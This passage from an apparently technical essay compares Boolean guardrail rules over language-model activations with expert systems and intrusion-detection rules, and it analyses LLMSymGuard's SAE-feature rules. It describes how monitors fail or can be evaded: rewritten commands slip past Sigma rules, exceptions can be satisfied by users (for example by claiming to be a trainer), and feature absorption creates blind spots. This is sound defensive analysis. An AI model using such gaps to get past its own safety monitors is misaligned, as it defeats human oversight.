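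XCON keeps a description of the order and the partly finished configuration in a working memory. On each cycle, it finds the rules whose conditions all match this description and applies one of them. That changes the memory, so different rules match on the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps. If one matching rule uses all the facts that another uses plus others, XCON applies the more specific one, since somebody presumably wrote it for that special case.

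In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders, and McDermott and a DEC engineer fixed errors after each batch of ten. The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten were in details that DEC's human configurers didn't work out at all. But in regular use between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90% right by then. The reports divided fairly evenly between wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, wrong input and mistaken complaints, so wrong or missing rules affected roughly 16% of orders.

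XCON improved with use. Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* list 1986 figures of 80,000 orders processed, 95–98% accuracy and savings of about $25 million a year.

### Three kinds of brittleness

People who call expert systems brittle may mean that the systems fail just outside their domain, that changing one rule disrupts another, or that they cost too much to maintain. A system can have any of these problems without the others.

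MYCIN's treatment of cholera is an example of the first. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss first. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that such systems focus on one task and often don't state the limits of their knowledge. A physician would presumably notice that the advice was incomplete. A guardrail that acts automatically has no such reader, and it does nothing when a new kind of harm matches none of its rules.

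XCON also had gaps in its rules. Its early version assumed that every computer would stand in an indefinitely long room, with the cabinets in a straight line, so it couldn't work out the exact length of some cables. McDermott's colleagues later added about 100 rules for floor layouts.

Interaction between rules is a separate problem. XCON gives priority to more specific rules, so adding one can stop an older, more general rule from firing even though nobody has changed the older rule. MYCIN checked a rule's conditions in order and stopped at the first false one, so their order determined which facts it looked for. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* showed that MYCIN's rule writers had built their consultation strategy into the choice and order of conditions. That made the rules harder to understand and modify, because the reasons for the order didn't appear in them.

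Guardrail rules avoid some of this. A AND B is equivalent to B AND A, and if rules only read triggers and never create facts for other rules, one rule can't set off or block another. Rules can still interfere with each other through a shared trigger. If an owner raises a trigger's threshold to reduce false alarms from one rule, every other rule that requires the trigger will miss more cases, and any rule that negates it may fire more often.

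XCON has the clearest record of maintenance effort. McDermott gives the early rule counts, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the 1987 figure.

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | First prototype, correct on simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special cases and more component types |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Complete rewrite |
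| December 1980 | about 850 | New capabilities and fixes from problem reports |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of growth |

By 1987, about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or some 3,100 rules a year and 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues judged the system's performance satisfactory but reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to change. DEC was writing XCON's successor in a new rule language.

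Some of this work arose because DEC kept changing what it sold. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. A learned system would also have needed new data and retraining. The growing difficulty of each change is better evidence against hand-written rules. McDermott saw an early form of this problem in 1980, when he found that adding rules one at a time had left duplicates and groups of narrow rules that a single general rule could replace. Removing these and simplifying the program's strategy eliminated about 150 rules, and the whole rewrite took four person-months.

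### The myth of modularity

Supporters of expert systems often claimed that their rules were modular, meaning that people could add or delete one without modifying the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1986 paper that went online much later, argue that this claim confuses two properties. Rules have syntactic modularity if the program still runs after someone adds or deletes a rule without rewriting the rest. They have semantic modularity if the remaining rules also stay as valid as they were. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that expert systems usually have only syntactic modularity.

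1. In pure logic, rules have both. "If two lines are parallel, they don't intersect" stays true whatever rules a programmer adds, unless one of them contradicts it.
2. A rule about uncertain matters claims that some evidence E should change belief in a hypothesis H by a certain amount. MYCIN attached one fixed number to each such rule, which assumes that the amount is the same whatever else is known.
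3. MYCIN's designers also wanted the program to combine evidence sensibly, so that, for example, the order in which it arrived made no difference. Any measure that meets their requirements must rise and fall with E's likelihood ratio, here comparing cases where H is true with cases where it is false.
4. When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, the measure is therefore independent of the other evidence only if the pieces are independent of each other both when H is true and when H is false.
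5. This is rarely so in practice. Whenever there are more than two competing hypotheses, "H is false" covers a mixture of situations, and a mixture usually makes the evidence dependent.

Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate the last step with three urns. The first contains equal numbers of black and white balls, the second only white balls, and the third only black balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. A black ball on the first draw has a probability of ½ whether or not the urn is the first one, so it provides no evidence either way. But if the first ball was white, the third urn is impossible, and a black ball on the next draw proves that the urn is the first one. The strength of the evidence from a black ball therefore depends on the earlier draws, so no fixed number can describe it.

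"Harmless" is a mixture of this kind, which is why a shared topic such as bank scams can make triggers raise false alarms together.

The argument also covers evidence with two possible causes. A burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but much less strongly after a radio report of an earthquake that could have set it off. The strength of the rule "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglary" therefore depends on the program's evidence about earthquakes.

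Noisy triggers raise the same difficulty when an owner adds a rule to a guardrail. Suppose that 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and that the existing rule, A AND B, flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. The owner considers adding A AND C, which has exactly the same figures when tested by itself. What it contributes depends on which exchanges the two rules have in common:

| Overlap between the two rules | Harmful flagged by either | Harmless flagged by either | Share of alarms that are real |
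|---|---|---|---|
| 75 harmful and no harmless exchanges | 85 | 40 | 68% |
| 60 harmful and all 20 harmless exchanges | 100 | 20 | 83% |

The new rule adds 5 detections and 20 false alarms in the first case, and 20 detections and no false alarms in the second. The owner cannot tell which case applies from the text of the rules or their separate test results.

A guardrail rule is still modular as a piece of logic, since "If A and C are true, block the reply" does the same thing whatever the other rules are. The rule's justification is not modular, whether it is that an exchange where A and C are true is probably harmful or that blocking it is worth the extra false alarms. A new rule can only add alarms, but a team has to test the whole rule set again to find out whether adding it was a good idea.

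Heckerman and Horvitz propose a weaker kind of modularity as a replacement. In an influence diagram, arrows show which facts directly affect the probability of others, and someone who adds a fact needs to reassess only the facts whose incoming arrows change. If the owner of the burglar alarm hears by telephone that it has gone off and then remembers that it is April Fools' Day, only the probability of the phone call needs revising. A guardrail team could use such a diagram to decide which rates to measure again if it knew which triggers influenced each other.

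### Why the rules worked anyway

The modularity argument shows that MYCIN relied on a false assumption, but not how much harm this did. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that Buchanan and Shortliffe, two of MYCIN's builders, admitted that many of its rules weren't semantically modular. The program still matched specialists on meningitis. Its builders could adjust the rules against real cases until they worked together, and the same combinations of facts keep coming up in a narrow domain. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the method for problems that can be described with a limited vocabulary and that need a single assessment of the data, not constant monitoring. A guardrail that reads a conversation token by token has to monitor constantly, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

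XCON had less trouble because its conditions were mostly matters of fact, such as whether a part was a terminal interface or whether a slot was free. In their follow-up, *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz argue that beliefs held with certainty are more modular than uncertain ones, which fits McDermott's experience. When some DEC customers wanted systems tailored to their needs, his team added about 100 rules and changed almost none of the old ones. Errors were also easy to trace. When an expert pointed out a faulty configuration, McDermott asked what XCON should have done, and the answer usually led to several new rules. This took a lot of work because XCON needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

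Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge for computers, blamed the brittleness of expert systems on their lack of such knowledge. A person with an unfamiliar problem can fall back on common sense or an analogy, but an expert system has only its rules. John Holland, best known for genetic algorithms, argued in 1986 that programs would have to learn their own rules to avoid brittleness.

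Lenat's diagnosis applies less well to triggers trained on a language model's activations. MYCIN could connect the symbol "rod-shaped" to other things only through its rules and tables. A trained trigger for requests for personal details might fire on "What was your first pet called?", a common security question, even if that question wasn't in its training examples, because the language model has already learned from a huge amount of text how such questions are used. But the trigger is sometimes wrong, whereas XCON could rely on its facts about parts and slots. Better generalisation therefore brings back the uncertainty that makes rules depend on one another.

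The formula itself doesn't generalise. GAVEL's phishing rule lists three directives: click, grant, and supply personal information. If a scam asks for gift cards and none of the three covers that request, the rule stays false, however well its triggers handle new wording. The owner has to add a fourth alternative to the OR, as McDermott would have done.

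## Intrusion detection: hand-written rules and learned signatures

Intrusion detection systems search network traffic or computer logs for signs of an attack. They are a closer precedent for guardrails than MYCIN and XCON are, because they monitor constantly, nearly everything they examine is harmless, and attackers try to evade them. Researchers have tested hand-written rules and learned detectors on the same attacks, so some direct comparisons are possible.

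### Snort, Sigma and YARA

Snort, an open-source program first released in 1998, compares network traffic with a list of rules. The following rule would raise an alert when a computer on the local network asks a website for a recipe, unless the request mentions soup:

```
alert tcp $HOME_NET any -> any 80 (msg:"Recipe requested";
  content:"GET"; content:"/recipes/"; content:!"soup"; sid:1000001;)
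```

The part before the bracket selects the traffic to check, here unencrypted web requests from the local network. Each "content" entry specifies text to look for. Snort joins the entries with AND, and the exclamation mark means NOT, so this rule has the form A AND B AND NOT C. Suricata, a similar program, uses nearly the same language. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders et al., 2025) describes options that let a Suricata rule store information from one connection and check it in another, or limit how often the rule raises an alert.

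Sigma is a format for rules about logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logins and newly started programs. Conversion tools translate a Sigma rule into the query language of an organisation's log-search product. One example in Wazuh's documentation fires if an event has a severity of at least 8 or the label "critical", unless a program called "monitor" produced it. Its form is (A OR B) AND NOT C. An ordinary Sigma rule checks each log record separately. The equivalent in a language model would be to require all the triggers on the same token.

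YARA rules search files, usually for malware. Their conditions can include counting rules, such as "any two of these five strings".

### Why defenders still use rules

Writing a rule requires no training data, so an expert can publish one within hours of studying a new attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security advice, suggests attaching a Sigma rule to the analysis of an attack so that other organisations can use the rule. An alert includes the rule's title and description, so the analyst knows which attack to check for. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) says that rules have survived the spread of machine learning because people can read them and adjust them step by step as conditions change.

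Teuwen and colleagues show that quick updates can matter. They studied a commercial security centre that updated its rules daily, and followed two of its customers for 390 days from June 2022. The centre reported 42 incidents in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded. Rules no more than a week old helped detect seven of them, and no older rule had caught four of those seven.

Old rules were also useful, since ten incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One of these rules dated from 2014 and targeted Zeus, a family of malware whose infected machines look up long series of random-looking web addresses to find their controller. The rule matches the general shape of those addresses and raises an alert only after several lookups. During the study it caught no Zeus infections, but it caught different malware that behaved the same way. A hand-written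 rule can therefore detect an unfamiliar variant if its author described a behaviour that the variants share.

### False alarms in the field

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined four years of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's network monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, for a security team of nine. Only 0.01% of the 115 million alerts were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched the activity it described but the activity had a legitimate reason. The network monitoring could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

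Detecting the individual signals more accurately would not remove benign triggers. When a trainer writes a mock phishing email for staff, the text contains all three phishing signals, so a rule that detects them correctly still raises an unwanted alarm.

The two customers that Teuwen and colleagues studied produced about 30 million alerts, or roughly 700,000 per incident. This count overstates the analysts' work because it includes alerts from rules that the centre had switched off for being too noisy. The centre had about 290,000 rules, but only 791 of the rules meant to prompt an investigation raised any alerts. About 80% of those 791 averaged less than one alert a day, while a small fraction caused most of the unnecessary work.

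Teuwen and colleagues compared rules for similar threats and found that those detecting a proxy for an attack created significantly more work than those detecting its direct effects. One such proxy rule flagged any program that identified itself by the default name of a popular programming library. Some malware does this, but so does ordinary software, and a single harmless program could set off an alert with every request it sent. Breadth made the Zeus rule useful, but rules that matched a more general pattern also usually created more work.

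When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exception using AND NOT. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced these exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, the main public collection of Sigma rules. In one case, a rule for detecting the deletion of important scheduled tasks also fired whenever Microsoft's antivirus software upgraded itself, so a maintainer excluded the accounts that computers use for their own upkeep.

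Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U checked the program that counted these changes against hand labels and found that about 17% of the changes it had classed as new exceptions were something else. Even after correcting for that, additions would outnumber removals by more than four to one. The researchers attribute the imbalance to the work involved. Someone dealing with a noisy rule has a reason to add an exception, but removing one requires finding out why it is there and whether anything still depends on it.

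Exceptions also create gaps in coverage. A program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions that referred to file paths. Exceptions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique as on other rules, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest exceptions first.

Long and Evans compared successive versions of the rules in SigmaHQ and in a collection from the software company Splunk. In each collection, about 56% of rules had changed their logic at least once. Between a quarter and a third alternated between covering more attacks and raising fewer false alarms, without stabilizing. These rules still needed much less upkeep than XCON, since even those whose logic changed had a median of only two changes.

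Many public rules get no upkeep. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U cite an analysis of 8.4 million YARA rules in 1,853 repositories, in which the median repository had been inactive for 782 days.

### How often a rewritten command gets past a Sigma rule

Attackers can download public rules and test their methods against them in private. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) measured how well this might work. They took all 292 Sigma rules that were used to monitor newly started programs on Windows in February 2021. For each rule, they tried to reproduce the behaviour it described and confirm that the rule fired. They then looked for a way to rewrite the command so that it had the same effect without triggering that rule or any additional one.

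Uetz and colleagues completely evaded 110 rules (38%). Another 19 (7%) had several alternative clauses, and they could evade some but not all of them, which brings the total evaded at least partly to 44%. Evasion might have been possible for 51 more, but they couldn't confirm it because they lacked the right software or the analysis would have taken too long. A further 12 rules were broken and didn't detect even what they were meant to.

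Every successful evasion rewrote the command without changing its effect. The rules matched text, and Windows accepts many spellings of one command. Rules of this type made up 41% of the Sigma collection and are especially easy to evade this way, so the evasion rate for the whole collection may be lower.

Uetz and colleagues then built AMIDES, a learned detector that runs beside the rules. It uses a standard classifier, a support vector machine, to judge whether a new command looks more like an attack or like harmless activity. The classifier learns from the search terms in the rules, as examples of attacks, and from two weeks of logged commands from an organisation with more than 50,000 users, as examples of harmless activity. The combined system raises an alarm if either a rule or the classifier fires, so the classifier can catch attacks that the rules miss but can't remove the rules' false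 alarms.

The test used 512 evasions that Uetz and colleagues had written by hand, along with the organisation's next two weeks of logs. At its default setting, AMIDES caught 358 of the evasions (70%) and raised no false alarms on 74.4 million harmless events. A lower threshold would have caught 26 more evasions (75% in total) but raised about 3,500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in ten would then have been real, even though the false positive rate would still have been below 0.005%.

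A second classifier, trained on 461 commands that had triggered the rules, also caught about 70%. The rule text was therefore as useful for training as real attack examples, and far easier to obtain.

The harmless events in this test were unusually uniform. They came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as PDF viewers, and the 155 million events in the four weeks involved only 266 program names. A company full of software developers would produce a much wider variety of commands, and probably some false alarms. When Uetz and colleagues added between 10% and 30% of the evasions to the training data, labelled as harmless, AMIDES caught significantly fewer of the rest, although it could still catch many without a false alarm.

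Uetz and colleagues also tested the rules harder than the classifier, AMIDES. They read each rule before trying to evade it, but they did not try to evade AMIDES. They accept that an attacker might manage it and leave the question to future work. The 44% therefore measures how often rules failed against deliberate evasion, while the 70% measures how well the classifier detected variants not designed to fool it. The study makes a good case for adding a learned detector to a set of rules, but doesn't show that the detector would be harder to evade.

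### Polygraph's three signatures

The rules and AMIDES differed in several ways, including who or what produced them and how they processed the text. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) kept more of these factors constant. They built three kinds of signature from the same pieces of data and compared how well each detected worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another.

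Polymorphic worms scramble most of their bytes each time they spread. A few short fragments have to stay the same, because the attack on the target software fails without them. Each of these fragments may also appear in harmless traffic, so a signature usually needs more than one.

Polygraph starts with a pool of suspicious network connections and a pool of innocent ones. It extracts the byte strings that recur in the suspicious pool and combines them in one of three ways:

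- A conjunction requires every fragment, in any order. This is an AND.
- An ordered sequence requires every fragment in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each fragment a score that depends on how often it occurs in each pool. It adds up the scores of the fragments that are present and compares the total with a threshold. This makes it a linear classifier, and its scores assume that the fragments occur independently.

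Newsome and colleagues tested the signatures on three real attacks, two against web servers and one against the domain name servers (DNS) that look up internet addresses. They filled the changeable bytes with random values to imitate a perfect scrambler. With at least three worm samples to learn from, no signature missed any worm, but the false positive rates differed, as the results for one of the web attacks and the DNS attack show:

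| Signature | Web attack | DNS attack |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared fragment | 92.5% | 0.33% |
| Best single fragment | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Ordered sequence | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Bayes | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

Requiring several fragments clearly reduced false alarms, but the web figures come from very few cases. The rates for the ordered sequence, the conjunction and the Bayes signature correspond to one, three and ten false alarms in 125,301 innocent connections. The DNS test is more reliable. In a million connections, the Bayes signature raised about 23 false alarms and the conjunction raised none.

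The Bayes signature did no better than the best single fragment because that fragment alone was enough to trigger it. In the DNS signature, the two fragments had scores of 4.33 and 1.76, and the threshold was 4.22. With any threshold between 4.33 and 6.09, the weighted sum would have required both fragments, making it equivalent to the conjunction. Newsome and colleagues suggest that they would have gotten such a threshold if they had set a stricter limit on false positives than 0.001% during training. The conjunction's advantage in this test therefore came from the choice of threshold.

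### Noisy and misleading samples

In practice, some innocent connections will end up in the suspicious pool. A simple conjunction can't handle this, because it keeps only the fragments that every sample contains, and an innocent sample may lack the ones that matter. Newsome and colleagues sorted the samples into groups of similar connections and built a separate conjunction or ordered sequence for each group. The Bayes method didn't need the grouping.

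Polygraph's test pools combined five worm samples with up to 50 innocent ones. All three forms of signature caught every worm as long as innocent samples made up no more than 80% of the pool. Beyond that, the Bayes signature failed completely, because Polygraph built it only from fragments that appeared in at least a fifth of the pool, and the worm's own fragments were now too rare. When 91% of the pool was innocent, the Bayes signature missed every worm and flagged about 10% of innocent connections. The grouped signatures still caught every worm and flagged at most about 1% more innocent connections than before. The one-fifth cut-off was adjustable, so the test doesn't show that weighted signatures must fail at that level of noise.

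The Bayes signature did better when samples were misleading in another way. Newsome and colleagues made worms whose changeable parts tended to resemble each other by coincidence. The conjunctions and ordered sequences required these coincidental fragments, so they missed later worms that lacked them until Polygraph had many more samples to learn from. The Bayes signature was hardly affected, because a worm could lack some of the fragments and still score above the threshold.

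The grouping step can go wrong as well. In *Hamsa*, Li, Sanghi and colleagues (2006) tested Polygraph on a pool in which half the samples were innocent and the worms contained fragments copied from that innocent traffic. Polygraph's signature missed every worm. Their own system, also called Hamsa, found the correct signature in both trials on the same data, even though it learns nearly the same form of rule, a conjunction that can also require a fragment to occur several times. They also proved that finding the best such signature in noisy data is computationally hard in general.

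Newsome and colleagues concluded that no form was best for every worm. They recommended generating all three and using the one that appeared to make the fewest errors.

### Sommer and Paxson's case against anomaly detectors

Polygraph and AMIDES learn from examples of attacks or descriptions of them. Other researchers hoped to catch new attacks by learning what normal traffic looks like and flagging whatever differs from it. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used these anomaly detectors after years of research, even though machine learning was working well for tasks such as product recommendation and spam filtering.

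They answer, in part, that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't. An anomaly detector has no examples of the attacks it should find, so it has to treat anything outside its training data as suspicious. Those data therefore need to cover nearly all normal activity.

Errors are also unusually harmful in intrusion detection. An online shop loses little when it recommends a book nobody wants, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, as Axelsson had calculated.

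A low false-alarm rate is hard to achieve because the volume of ordinary network traffic, and the mix of programs that produce it, can change sharply within hours for innocent reasons. A detector that looks for unusual traffic will therefore flag a lot of harmless activity.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what its operator needs to know. An anomaly alert indicates only that some traffic is unusual, so the analyst has to work out whether it is an attack, which can depend on the organisation's policies. A sudden large transfer of files might be routine at a film studio but alarming at a law firm. When an alert comes from a rule written for a known attack, the analyst at least knows what to look for.

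They did not argue against machine learning in general. They recommended giving a detector a narrow task, limiting the consequences of errors, and finding out which properties of the data it responds to before trusting its results. AMIDES follows much of this advice. It looks for variants of attacks that the rules already describe, and with each alarm it lists the ten rules the attacker most likely evaded. The correct rule was first on the list for 63% of the evasions AMIDES detected and somewhere on the list for 95%.

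Most learned monitors for language models avoid the first of these problems because they are trained on examples of both harmful and harmless text. The consequences of errors and the shifts in harmless traffic remain problems. Kramár and colleagues saw such a shift when long prompts set off an existing probe design too often. The semantic gap is smaller for a probe trained on one named harm. But the probe's score doesn't identify which part of a request caused the alarm, while a Boolean rule can at least list the triggers that were true.

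Field data can also mislead a learned detector. Yang and colleagues argue that failed attacks and benign triggers add noise to the training labels of any system that learns to spot successful attacks. The trainer's mock phishing email creates the same difficulty for a probe, which will learn to flag the email if the training set labels it harmful and otherwise has to learn to tell it apart from a real scam.

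### From logs to model internals

The exceptions in Sigma rules are the most direct warning for guardrails. If fraud trainers complain that a phishing rule blocks their work, its owner will probably add a NOT, like the fourth trigger in the earlier example, which cut false alarms about tenfold. Sigma's history suggests that such exceptions will accumulate unless someone is assigned to review them. Before adding one, the owner should also check whether a user could make it true at will, for instance by claiming to be a trainer.

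A team could also adapt AMIDES's design to guardrails by running a learned classifier alongside its rules, training it on text that matches the rules, and attaching the most similar rule to each of the classifier's alarms.

Polygraph's conjunctions relied on bytes that every working copy of a worm had to include to exploit the vulnerable software. A phishing message similarly has to ask its victim for something, but that doesn't guarantee that the model's activations will cross the threshold of a trigger for such requests. A rule writer can still prefer triggers for what the harm requires, such as "asks for personal details" rather than "mentions a bank". Teuwen and colleagues favour direct signs of an attack over proxies for the same reason.

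The evasion rates for Sigma rules don't carry over to rules over a model's internal features. Sigma rules failed because the same command can be written in many ways, whereas a trigger that reads activations may stay true through many changes of wording. But that trigger can also miss its concept when the wording is ordinary, a source of error that Sigma's text matching doesn't have.

Rules over a model's internal features are also harder to share than intrusion detection rules. A Sigma rule can work in thousands of organisations because Windows records the same events in the same fields on every machine. A rule that refers to feature 4,512 of one SAE is meaningless for any other model. Rules over named concepts, like GAVEL's, are easier to share, but each team still has to train and check its own detectors.

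This also limits what an auditor can learn from the rule. The text of a Sigma rule fully determines which log records it matches, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U could measure nine years of narrowing without access to any organisation's logs. In a guardrail, a retrained detector or a new threshold can change which conversations the formula "A AND B" blocks, even though its text stays the same. An audit of a guardrail therefore has to cover the detectors and their thresholds as well as changes to the formulas.

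## LLMSymGuard: AND, OR and counting rules over sparse autoencoder features

LLMSymGuard, which Aswal and Hudelot released in August 2025 and have since renamed ConceptGuard, blocks prompts with Boolean rules over SAE features. A language model picks out the features that seem meaningful, so nobody chooses the concepts in advance, and a short formula over those features determines whether to block a prompt. Aswal and Hudelot tried five formulas on the same features, so their results give a rough idea of how much the formula matters.

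### From 8,192 features to 134

Aswal and Hudelot trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers. They trained it for 300 steps on about 1.2 million tokens, whereas public SAEs for open models are often trained on billions.

Aswal and Hudelot discarded most of the features as dead because they hardly ever fired, though they acknowledge that some may have been useful. For each remaining feature, they collected the 100 tokens that activated it most strongly and had a language model judge whether the list was junk or had a recognisable meaning. This left 134 "rich" features, or 1.6% of the SAE's features.

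Each rich feature became a trigger. For every rule except the AND rule, the best threshold was the feature's average activation plus 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations.

### Results of the five rules

The test used 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts. For comparison, Aswal and Hudelot measured how often the model on its own refused or evaded the prompts, and how often Llama-Guard-3-1B flagged them. Llama Guard is a language model, about the same size as the model tested, that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

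| Guardrail | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| AND: all 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |
| OR: any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 features on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| At least 10 firings in total | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 39.2% | 0% |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |

The AND rule never fired, which is unsurprising. If 134 independent triggers were each true on 99% of harmful prompts, all of them would be true together on only 26%.

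The OR has the opposite problem. It flags most prompts, whether they are harmful (TPR 92.8%) or safe (FPR 91.2%). If the features fired independently, each would need to fire on only 1.9% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of safe prompts to produce these rates. On these numbers, a single feature firing is almost no evidence of harm.

The counting rules did much better, so several features firing together must be more informative than one. The two rules that count firings over the prompt use different minimums and may use different thresholds, so the gap between them doesn't show which way of counting is better. Requiring eight features to fire on one token worked best, catching 22 more harmful prompts than the ten-firings rule and flagging five fewer safe ones.

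These results also suggest that the features' errors are far from independent. If each of 134 features fired independently on 1.8% of safe prompts, about 0.3% of safe prompts would contain eight active features anywhere in the text. In the test, 21.6% of safe prompts had eight active features on a single token. A lower threshold for this rule could explain some of this roughly 70-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

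### How good is the best rule?

Aswal and Hudelot ranked the settings for each rule by TPR minus FPR and reported the best. If they used the same 500 prompts to choose and score the settings, as their presentation suggests, the reported rates are somewhat optimistic.

TPR minus FPR is also a poor guide to whether a guardrail is usable, because it gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of misses. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, a million exchanges would include 100 harmful ones. The eight-on-one-token rule would flag 79 of them, along with about 216,000 harmless exchanges, so only one alarm in 2,700 would be real. Llama Guard would flag 39 of the harmful exchanges. It raised no false alarms on 250 prompts, but with a sample that small, its true FPR could be as high as 1.2%. Even at that rate, about one alarm in 300 would be real.

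Aswal and Hudelot conclude that symbolic guardrails can significantly outperform safety-tuned baselines. The table doesn't establish this, because it compares Llama Guard at an FPR near zero with rules at FPRs above 20%. The comparison would be fairer if Llama Guard's FPR were raised by also flagging a random 21.6% of the prompts it would otherwise pass. Its TPR would then rise to 52%, still well below the rule's 78.8%, so the features do contain useful information about harm. But Llama Guard can do better than random flagging, because the probability it gives to the word "unsafe" can serve as a graded score. A proper comparison would lower the threshold on that score, which might eliminate the rule's advantage.

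The five rules treat all 134 features as interchangeable, and none has a form like A AND (B OR C), so they don't encode any knowledge of how a scam or a threat works. Aswal and Hudelot leave rules for particular kinds of harm to future work. LLMSymGuard therefore mainly tests counting, and its high FPRs are weak evidence against rules that people write with a policy in mind.

### Do the features mean what their labels suggest?

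A rule for a particular harm needs features that respond to that harm and little else. Aswal and Hudelot sorted the rich features into categories based on the ten prompts that activated each one most. Of the 134 features, 131 belonged to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", 87 to hate speech and discrimination, 74 to privacy and 70 to misinformation. On average, each feature belonged to more than three categories.

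Aswal and Hudelot attribute the figure of 131 partly to their data, in which illegal activities covered a large share of the labels. Suppose one prompt out of the ten is enough to put a feature in a category, and 32% of all prompts are about illegal activities. A feature that picked its ten prompts at random would then have a 98% chance of ending up in the category, which works out to 131 of 134 features. Features could therefore get this label without having any special connection to crime.

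The LLMSymGuard paper's examples of rich features include one that responded to "vulnerabilities", "security" and "systems", which might suggest hacking, but also to "prices", "leaf", "screenplay" and "animals". A trigger labelled "hacking" that used this feature would raise some false alarms on unrelated text.

The choice of layer may be partly responsible. In the first layer, the model has combined information from different tokens only once, so a feature there mostly reflects individual words and their immediate associations. But whether a request for "instructions" is dangerous depends on the rest of the sentence. The short training run may also have contributed. Both could be fixed, so LLMSymGuard's results are weak evidence of what a better SAE in a later layer would achieve.

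### Splitting and absorption

Better SAEs have other problems, such as feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad one. A small SAE might have one feature for scams, and a larger one might have separate features for bank scams, romance scams and fake lotteries. An author who wants a trigger for scams in general then has to find all the narrow features and join them with OR. Joining them with AND would miss nearly all scams, because hardly any text is about all three.

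Absorption is harder to notice. It happens because training rewards an SAE for using few active features:

1. Suppose an SAE has a feature for scams and another for banks. To rebuild the activation for a bank scam, it has to use both.
2. It can do the same job with one active feature if it learns a feature for bank scams that includes the general "scam" part of the activation.
3. Once it has that feature, the general scam feature can stay at zero on bank scams without making the reconstruction any worse.
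4. The general feature still fires on romance scams and fake lotteries. Anyone who reads the texts that activate it most will label it "scams", and nothing in those texts reveals the gap.

Bal (2026) recounts in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that David Chanin and colleagues found features in the SAEs of real language models that appeared to stand for one clear concept but failed to fire on inputs where the concept was plainly present. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

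This lowers the TPR of an AND most, because an AND needs every trigger to fire. In the phishing rule, each of the three triggers has a TPR of 95%. Suppose that trigger A, "claims to come from a bank", is an SAE feature and that a narrower feature for messages about frozen accounts absorbs it on a fifth of phishing messages. A's TPR falls to 76%. If errors are otherwise independent, the TPR of A AND B AND C falls from 85.7% to 68.6%. The TPR of a rule that needs any two of the three falls only from 99.3% to 97.5%, and the TPR of the OR hardly changes.

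The new misses are also concentrated in one kind of message. The AND rule lets through every phishing message about a frozen account, however blatant, and a test set without such messages would not reveal this failure. If the feature appears after NOT, absorption causes false alarms instead, because the exception fails to apply when it should.

An owner who finds the gap can fix it by replacing A with "A OR frozen account". But the owner has to know which narrower feature is responsible, and adding that feature to the rule also adds its false alarms.

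### An audit of features that never fire

Bal examined a more extreme failure, in which a feature never fires for the concept it appears to represent. This can happen because an SAE feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights determine when the feature fires, and the decoder weights give the direction it then adds to the rebuilt activation. Researchers often check only the decoder weights, although a trigger depends entirely on the encoder. They count a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder direction is close enough to the concept's own direction, for instance with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical.

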